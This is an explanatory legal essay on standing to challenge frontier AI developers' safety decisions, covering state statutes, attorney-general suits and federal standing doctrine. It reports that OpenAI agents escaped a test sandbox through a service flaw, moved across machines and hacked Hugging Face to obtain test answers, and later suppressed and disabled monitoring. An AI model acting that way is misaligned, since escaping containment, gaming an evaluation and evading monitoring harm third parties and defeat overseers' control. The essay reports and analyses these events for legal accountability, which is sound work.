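# Who should have standing to challenge AI developers' safety decisions in court

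## Safety decisions, legal duties and the meaning of standing

Standing is the legal right of a person or body to bring a particular claim in court. In artificial intelligence (AI), it determines who, other than the developers of the most capable models, can have a judge examine how those developers test, contain, monitor and release them. Nearly all the law on standing predates these models. It grew out of disputes about pollution, fraud on the government and misleading statements to investors, and courts are only now starting to apply it to AI developers.

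A developer might test a finished model and decide that its safeguards are good enough for release. An outsider, perhaps a researcher or a nonprofit group, might read the published test results, think the safeguards are inadequate, and want a judge to review the decision before anyone is hurt. But American courts mostly hear disputes in which the plaintiff has already lost something and wants the defendant to pay for it.

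One pending lawsuit comes close to a direct challenge to a developer's safety decisions. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It wants an order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Hugging Face, whose systems were hacked, is not the plaintiff, so a judge will probably have to decide what entitles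 LASST to sue.

### The decisions and the duties

An outsider might want a court to review how a developer trained a model, whether it should have continued after a dangerous ability appeared, and how tightly it contained the model during testing. The outsider might also question whether the developer should have released the model, and with what safeguards, or how closely it monitors the model both in customers' use and inside the company. Other challenges might concern what the developer reported to the authorities after something went wrong, or what it told the public about any of these matters. Outsiders can see releases and public statements from the first day, but they may learn of a failure in containment or monitoring late or never, because both happen inside the company.

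No single law covers the whole list. The nearest thing to one is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) described it as probably the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country from its effective date, January 1, 2026. The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on "large" ones, whose revenue (with that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the enacted text, which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties are these:

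- A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten matters, among them the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the review before release or extensive internal use, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played.
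- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and no large one may make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

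"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

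SB 53 limits what any plaintiff could do with it because each developer writes its own safety framework. The act lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, and a developer that materially changes its framework need only publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. An outsider who thinks a safeguard is too weak therefore cannot show a violation of the framework duty if the framework promised nothing stronger.

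The reporting duty is also narrower than its name suggests. Critical safety incidents are loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, and a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, it would probably qualify only under that clause.

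New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The framework duty in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* matches California's almost word for word, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each matter. The law firm Davis Polk identifies the larger differences: New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, gives a state office power to make rules, and does not protect whistleblowers. The rulemaking power may matter most, since rules could make general duties more specific and a breach easier to identify.

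Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026. Its act goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. The legislature has not adopted them, but if it did, developers would have an external standard that they could breach.

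Older, more general laws fill some of the gaps. Consumer protection statutes forbid deceptive business practices, and many also forbid unfair ones, so they suit disputes about what a developer told the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that the company had made unfounded claims of safety. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, so consumer protection law may also cover containment decisions.

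Negligence is broader still. Everyone owes a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and the duty covers training, testing and storage as well as release. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Two years later, at least the escape is no longer hypothetical. The paper also notes that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave rights and remedies under other law intact, so a developer's failure to follow its safety framework could still count against it in an ordinary negligence case. But negligence requires damage, so no one has a right to compensation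 from a careless developer until they have suffered some.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as public health or safety. A public nuisance suit can be brought earlier, because a court can order the defendant to stop. But the claim belongs primarily to public officials, and a private plaintiff generally has to show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's.

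### Standing, cause of action and merits

A cause of action is the rule of law that gives a plaintiff a claim. A plaintiff needs both a cause of action and standing, and having one does not establish the other. The merits are a separate question of whether the defendant did what the rule forbids. People often confuse the three, which is misleading in AI cases because a court can dismiss a suit without deciding whether the model was safe.

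If an escaped model wrecks a business's servers, the business has standing because it has suffered a loss. It would still lose a suit under the RAISE Act, because the legislature expressly declined to create a private right of action, a clause letting private persons sue over a violation. California's act also leaves its civil penalties to the Attorney General, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it contains no comparable express bar on private suits. If the business sued for negligence, it would have both standing and a cause of action, but it could still lose on the merits if the developer's precautions were reasonable. If a legislature let "any person" sue when a developer violates its safety framework, the researcher who read the test results would have a cause of action, but a federal court might still dismiss the case for lack of standing.

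The reason lies in Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show to meet that limit:

1. **Injury in fact.** The plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent.
2. **Causation.** The harm is fairly traceable to the conduct that the plaintiff is challenging.
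3. **Redressability.** A ruling for the plaintiff would probably remedy the harm.

In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted federally funded projects abroad from a duty to consult on endangered species. Two members had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant and intended to return some day. The Court held that "some day" plans did not show an imminent injury, so the groups lost without a ruling on whether the rule was lawful. A researcher worried about an AI model is in a similar or worse position, because they cannot make the injury imminent by planning a trip. Whether increased risk or withheld safety information can itself count as an injury is a separate, contested question.

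Plaintiffs must also establish standing for each remedy they want. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) the Supreme Court let a man whom police had choked seek damages, but not an order against future chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

Article III does not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), so each state sets its own standing rule. California's constitution has no "case or controversy" clause, as its supreme court noted in *Weatherford v. City of San Rafael* (2017), and standing there depends largely on the statute under which the plaintiff sues. New York's courts have chosen to require an injury in fact. The same complaint can therefore fail in federal court and proceed in state court, and a state legislature has some freedom to grant standing to plaintiffs who would lack it in federal court.

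### People who have already been harmed

Standing is not an obstacle for a family suing over a death. The death is a concrete and particular injury, the family attributes it to the defendant's product, and courts have long awarded damages as a remedy. State wrongful-death statutes give relatives a cause of action. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that another set of parents alleges ChatGPT drew up the schedule their daughter followed to come off her anti-seizure medication before she died. There are now enough of these cases that California's courts handle many of them in one coordinated proceeding.

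The parties dispute the merits and, sometimes, the cause of action. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers, since most states have not settled whether software is a "product" under the stricter rules for defective goods. But negligence does not cover every injury. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot engages a child in sexualized conversation and causes severe distress, the victim has a real injury and therefore standing. Ramakrishnan writes that neither victim has a negligence claim under existing doctrine, because the duty of care covers purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. He wants courts to widen the duty. Claims over physical harm have fared better. In *Garcia v.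 Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

Suits like these press developers to take care, but they are a poor way to review a safety decision in advance because they come after the harm. As van der Merwe and his co-authors observe, the threat of damages also stops growing once damages exceed what the company is worth, so it weakens for the catastrophes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. Ramakrishnan also objects that fear of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models. He proposes regulation before the fact, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the developer's work. The argument about standing begins with whether private plaintiffs should help enforce such rules.

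### The available routes

Two of the routes below, citizen suits and qui tam suits, need a statute that creates them. In a citizen suit, a private person or group sues, with a legislature's permission, to make a violator comply with a public law. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name for a share of the recovery. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act authorizes these suits.

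| Route | Who sues | What they must show | Who controls the case | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement | An attorney general or regulator | A violation; no injury of their own | The government office | The government, sometimes consumers |
| Injury suit | The injured person or family | Harm, a breach of duty, and a causal link | The plaintiff | The plaintiff |
| Suit by an organization | A nonprofit or association | Harm to itself or to a member, and a cause of action | The organization | Often nobody; the aim is usually a court order |
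| Citizen suit | Anyone the statute authorizes | A violation and, in federal court, injury in fact | The plaintiff, unless the government is already prosecuting | The government, under the federal environmental statutes |
| Qui tam suit | A relator, often an insider | Under the federal False Claims Act, fraud on the government; no injury of their own | The relator, unless the government takes over | The government, less the relator's share |
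| Investor suit | Shareholders | A loss from misleading statements, or a breach of duty to the company | The lead investor and its lawyers | Investors, or the company if they sue on its behalf |

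## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

Only the state attorney general can enforce the frontier AI statutes of California and New York. Under California's statute, SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement the statute prohibits, or departs from its own safety framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53 but face no fine under it.

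New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The legislature first passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, which the final amendment lowered, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York will also have a dedicated supervisory office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will fund the office through assessments, according to an online wiki's article on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, so it should depend less on the state budget than an attorney general does.

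Large developers under the act have yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company of that size could absorb a single fine as a cost of doing business, though fines for several violations could add up. SB 53's clause provides only for penalties and does not mention orders to delay a release or rebuild a test environment, so an attorney general who wants such an order has to rely on another law.

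### From complaint to court order

A public enforcement case can start with an incident in the news, a report the developer had to file, or a complaint from an outsider. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but people who use it have no right to a reply.

The attorney general's office decides whether to investigate. California law lets it serve subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony, before it sues, and it can ask a court to enforce them. A private plaintiff can compel a company to hand over documents only after suing, so it must base its complaint on information that is already public.

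Next, the office decides whether to sue, settle or drop the matter. If it sues, it has to prove a violation, but it does not have to show that it was injured, because it represents the public. Finally, a judge orders a remedy, or the parties agree on one in a settlement that a court can enforce. Until then, the company can usually continue as before unless a judge grants a temporary order.

### The Midas Project's allegation

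SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released in early February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts its models by risk, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity.

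The framework prescribed extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, relying instead on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

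This was about as good a test case as SB 53 is likely to produce. A judge would have had to decide whether the framework required one condition or two and, if two, how autonomous the model was. Courts routinely answer both kinds of question, with help from experts on the factual ones, and neither would have required the judge to decide how safe an AI model should be. But only the state attorney general's office could bring the case, and it told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

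No suit over the release appears to have followed. The office may have found no violation, thought the evidence too weak, or never investigated. Offices have good reasons to keep investigations confidential, but outsiders therefore can't tell which happened, and other developers haven't learned how California interprets an ambiguous framework.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting duty

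The July incident was different because OpenAI's models hacked a third party. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods.

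KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, since nobody died or was injured and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception, and never told the models to leave the sandbox. The state would still have to satisfy the act's deception clause, which is a lot to prove to enforce a reporting duty.

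The case therefore began because of the victim's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced its own role on July 21. If the models had broken into a less watchful company, or stayed inside OpenAI's network, the Attorney General might have had nothing to investigate.

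### *California v. OpenAI*

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

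The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the section of the Civil Code under which public officials can act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. That law could still play a part, because the UCL treats a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But the state's main claims do not need SB 53, and the two cited laws allow court orders that SB 53's enforcement clause does not.

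Bonta argues that OpenAI both deceived the public and endangered it. He says the company told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when its test environment was flawed and it had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks. He also says OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards anyway, and exposed everyone with an internet connection to the risk. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack foreseeable. This matters legally because the state wants a judge to examine the company's decisions about containment and monitoring rather than the strangeness of the models.

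The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) says the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them and the UCL does not provide them.

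The size of the penalty will depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer, as a California appeals court did in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) when it upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of surgical mesh.

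The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, holding that nuisance law does not extend to making and selling lawful products. California's precedent applies in San Francisco. OpenAI's testing also looks more like a traditional nuisance, in which a dangerous activity affects the neighbors, than like the sale of a product.

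In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last point, alleging that the company answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No ruling had been reported by early December.

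### Other states, the FTC and the European Commission

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the intrusion, over a different safety decision, the release of ChatGPT to the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits and a court order, and it names Altman personally as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General pleads, as the state's consumer statute requires, that the office has investigated and determined that the suit serves the public interest. That determination takes the place of the injury in fact that a private plaintiff must show in federal court.

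After the intrusion, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent, the coalition faulted the company for failing to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. These requests were not binding, but they went beyond what SB 53 requires. Iowa went further in October, with the count over agent testing in its own suit against OpenAI.

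The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC relies on its broad power over unfair or deceptive practices, but its remedies are weaker than a state's. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its most direct way of recovering consumers' money. The agency usually obtains an order governing a company's future conduct, and the company can be fined if it violates the order.

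The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as December, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million under the American statutes. It is less clear whether the act applies, because some lawyers read its research exemption as covering tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

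### How quickly officials acted

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role in the intrusion | 0 |
| August 4 | Attorneys general write to OpenAI | 14 |
| September 30 | California serves its subpoena | 71 |
| November 16 | California sues | 118 |

Four months from disclosure to lawsuit is fast for this kind of enforcement. A coalition of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on children in November 2021, and 33 states sued Meta, Instagram's owner, almost two years later. Florida's pace is harder to measure because its complaint covers years of conduct, but it sued more than a year after one of the events behind its inquiries, a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

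Four months is slow relative to the pace of AI development. Boone recounts that early in October, while California's subpoena was outstanding, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Filing a suit also doesn't immediately produce a remedy. LASST, the nonprofit that wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, had also sued OpenAI by the end of September, about seven weeks or more before the state did. The state used part of that time to gather evidence that LASST could not demand before suing.

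### Why outsiders cannot make an official sue

If Bonta's office had declined to act despite perfect evidence from the Midas Project, the group could have complained to the press or the legislature, but it almost certainly could not have challenged the decision in court. Two Supreme Court decisions explain the federal version of this rule.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to intervene because states planned to execute them with drugs it had not approved for lethal injections. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. It thought agencies were better placed than judges to weigh the considerations behind such a refusal, which include the strength of the evidence, the cost of the case and the other work staff could be doing. Congress can override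 the presumption with a statute that tells the agency when it must act.

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that federal officials were arresting fewer immigrants than the law required. The statute said officials "shall" make certain arrests, and a lower court had found that the policy cost the states money. The Supreme Court still ruled, eight to one, that the states lacked standing. The majority relied on an older principle that nobody has a legally recognized interest in the prosecution of someone else. It left open the possibility of standing in other cases, such as one in which an agency had wholly abandoned its duties, but a researcher who wants the FTC to pursue one AI developer would fall far short of that example.

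State courts are not bound by either decision, but they reach much the same result. A California court can order an official to perform a duty that leaves no room for choice, but deciding whether to sue is not such a duty. Even a rich and determined complainant may not get the state's support. In April 2025, Bonta's office declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying it did not see how the action served the public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*).

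Legislatures could require regulators to answer complaints. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a person whose complaint gets no answer within three months can take the regulator to court. The court can make the regulator deal with the complaint, though it will not necessarily order a fine. A similar clause in SB 53 would have given the Midas Project an answer without letting it sue OpenAI. The EU's AI Act gives complainants weaker rights than the data protection regulation does. A company that builds on another's model may lodge a complaint about it, but the act does not oblige the Commission to open a case.

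### The case for leaving enforcement to officials

One argument for exclusive public enforcement is accountability. Voters in 43 states, including California and Florida, elect the attorney general and can remove one who brings foolish cases, while nobody elects the director of a nonprofit. An official also has to consider how a suit would harm the rest of the state, which matters in California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters. The same concern could make an office too lenient with them.

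Political pressure is a stronger objection to federal enforcement than to state enforcement. Bonta is a Democrat and the attorneys general of Florida and Iowa are Republicans, so the state suits against OpenAI are hard to dismiss as partisan. Federal enforcement depends far more on one administration. President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Justice Department has tried to end a private suit against the AI company xAI. If a federal law made the FTC or the Justice Department its only enforcer, a president who disliked the law could nearly end its enforcement, and after *United States v. Texas* few outsiders could challenge that in court.

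A single enforcer should also be more consistent. If dozens of plaintiffs could sue over the same ambiguous sentence in a safety framework, judges might read it in different ways, and developers would not know how to comply.

Public enforcers have not provided much consistency. Only one office enforces SB 53, and it has not said publicly how it interprets OpenAI's framework. Outside SB 53, each state chooses its own laws and remedies, so OpenAI faces negligence and strict liability claims in Florida but only a nuisance claim in California.

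The best argument for enforcement by officials is that they can get confidential information. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua, but acknowledged more than 80 to California's investigators. No private group could have obtained the higher number before suing. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of internal risk and exempts these from public records requests, so officials can learn of dangers that outsiders cannot. But if Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, a company can still withhold a good deal from the state.

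It is less certain that attorneys general have the expertise they need. Klonick (2026), writing in Lawfare soon after OpenAI's announcement, argued that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Bonta's complaint mostly avoids that problem because it focuses on the test environment and the monitoring. But a court order will have to be more specific than a complaint, and someone in the attorney general's office will have to judge whether a rebuilt sandbox is good enough.

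Enforcement takes staff, and there seem to be no published figures for how many people in any attorney general's office work on frontier AI. The California complaint, a single case against one developer, lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to shrink the agency to about 1,100 people, who handle consumer protection and antitrust across the economy. An office with so few people to spare will tend to pursue the most visible target.

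The record so far fits that expectation. All the state suits described above are against OpenAI. Yet evaluators have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems or on prompts to restrain models during testing, according to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Suing the company with the worst known incident is a sensible use of eight lawyers, and its competitors may become more careful as a result. But a busy attorney general is less likely to sue a developer whose failures have stayed out of the news, which is one reason for proposals to let private plaintiffs sue as well. Four nonprofits have already sued under the UCL, in a November complaint that names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI.

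## Whether a risk or missing information counts as an injury

Anyone who sues in federal court before an AI model has harmed them must persuade a judge that the risk itself counts as an injury. In 2025 Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI on this basis without hiring counsel. According to the court order in Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt wanted urgent intervention to protect the state's residents from "imminent and potentially irreversible harm" by systems that Hunt said OpenAI had deployed without adequate safety measures. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety created a personal stake in the case. The judge found no standing, but Midpage notes that Hunt had until October 8 to amend most of the claims.

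Part of Hunt's problem was that the danger threatened everyone in Hawaii and had no date, so it was neither particular to Hunt nor imminent. Most model releases raise the same problem because they add a small, uncertain risk to everyone's life. Still, federal courts have sometimes accepted a risk as an injury, and some of those cases are fairly similar to the AI problem.

### How likely the harm must be

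The stricter of two standards comes from the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A federal statute had widened the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged it because they talked regularly with people the government might target. An appeals court accepted that they faced an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

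The majority listed five things that would all have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts and use this statute instead of its other surveillance powers. A special court would have to approve, the interception would have to succeed, and the plaintiffs would have to be part of the intercepted conversations. The majority was especially reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers would act.

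The plaintiffs also said they were already paying for precautions, such as traveling to meet contacts in person. The Court refused to count these costs, because otherwise anyone could get standing by spending money on a precaution. A company's spending on extra security because it fears escaped AI agents would not count either, unless the threat was already serious enough to count as an injury.

The Supreme Court made the standard less clear in a footnote in *Clapper*, where it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm but did not settle whether this differed from "certainly impending" harm. SCOTUSblog described substantial confusion among people who follow the subject. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court presented the two standards as alternatives, so a plaintiff who meets either one may proceed.

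In that case an anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements before the state could enforce it against the group again. The Court found the threat of enforcement substantial because a panel of a state commission had already found probable cause against the group, anyone could file a new complaint, and the commission handled 20 to 80 complaints a year.

Past incidents could help an AI plaintiff in the same way. OpenAI's admitted losses of control during testing make another escape easy to believe. But the plaintiff would have to show that the next escape is likely to reach its own systems, and Hugging Face could do that better than almost anyone else. Courts may also be stricter with an AI plaintiff than they were in the Ohio case, since they have long allowed early challenges to laws that threaten people with prosecution for their speech.

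Neither standard specifies how probable a harm must be. Sand argues in *Standing Uncertainty* that the footnote in *Clapper* contains an expected-value test, in which a judge would multiply the probability of a harm by its size. A 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe might then count as an injury, while the same chance of a minor harm would not. This reading would strongly favor plaintiffs suing AI developers, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. The majority in *Clapper* denied standing because the alleged harm depended on too long a chain of events, and it did not calculate an expected value.

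### Damages and court orders

Whether a risk counts as an injury depends as much on the remedy sought as on the probability of harm. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had compared only first and last names when it marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 of these people sought damages. The agency had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that this injured them in much the same way as defamation. The other 6,332 had no standing because the alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

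The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any moment. The Court replied that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction, an order to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone does not support a claim for damages. Its example was a woman driving home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue for damages if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely. The Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could itself be an injury.

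A challenge to an AI safety decision before any harm therefore has to seek an injunction, which is usually what outsiders want anyway. A legislature cannot get around the rule in federal court by promising everyone a payment. The Court imagined a law that gave every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that broke a pollution law, and said that people the pollution had not harmed still could not sue. A federal right to safe AI would presumably meet the same objection. The vote was again five to four, and the dissenters would have deferred to Congress's judgment that the violations deserved a remedy.

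Judges have begun to apply these rules to AI companies, so far in disputes about copyright and privacy. In 2024 a New York federal judge dismissed a suit by news outlets that accused OpenAI of stripping copyright information from articles it used for training. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that she relied on *TransUnion*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), the outlets could not get damages because they had alleged no actual adverse effect, or an injunction because they had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles without the missing information.

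MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that a privacy suit over Google's Gemini features failed in a similar way in July 2026, though the judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. According to Inside Class Actions, they had described the data that Gemini "could have" accessed but not the data it did access. The judge also refused to consider an injunction because users could remove the risk by switching the feature off. That reason would not apply to a bystander, who cannot switch off somebody else's AI agent.

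Article III applies in federal court even when the claim rests on state law, so a developer might want to move a state case there. But if the federal judge finds that the plaintiff lacks standing, the judge normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

### The arithmetic of a small risk

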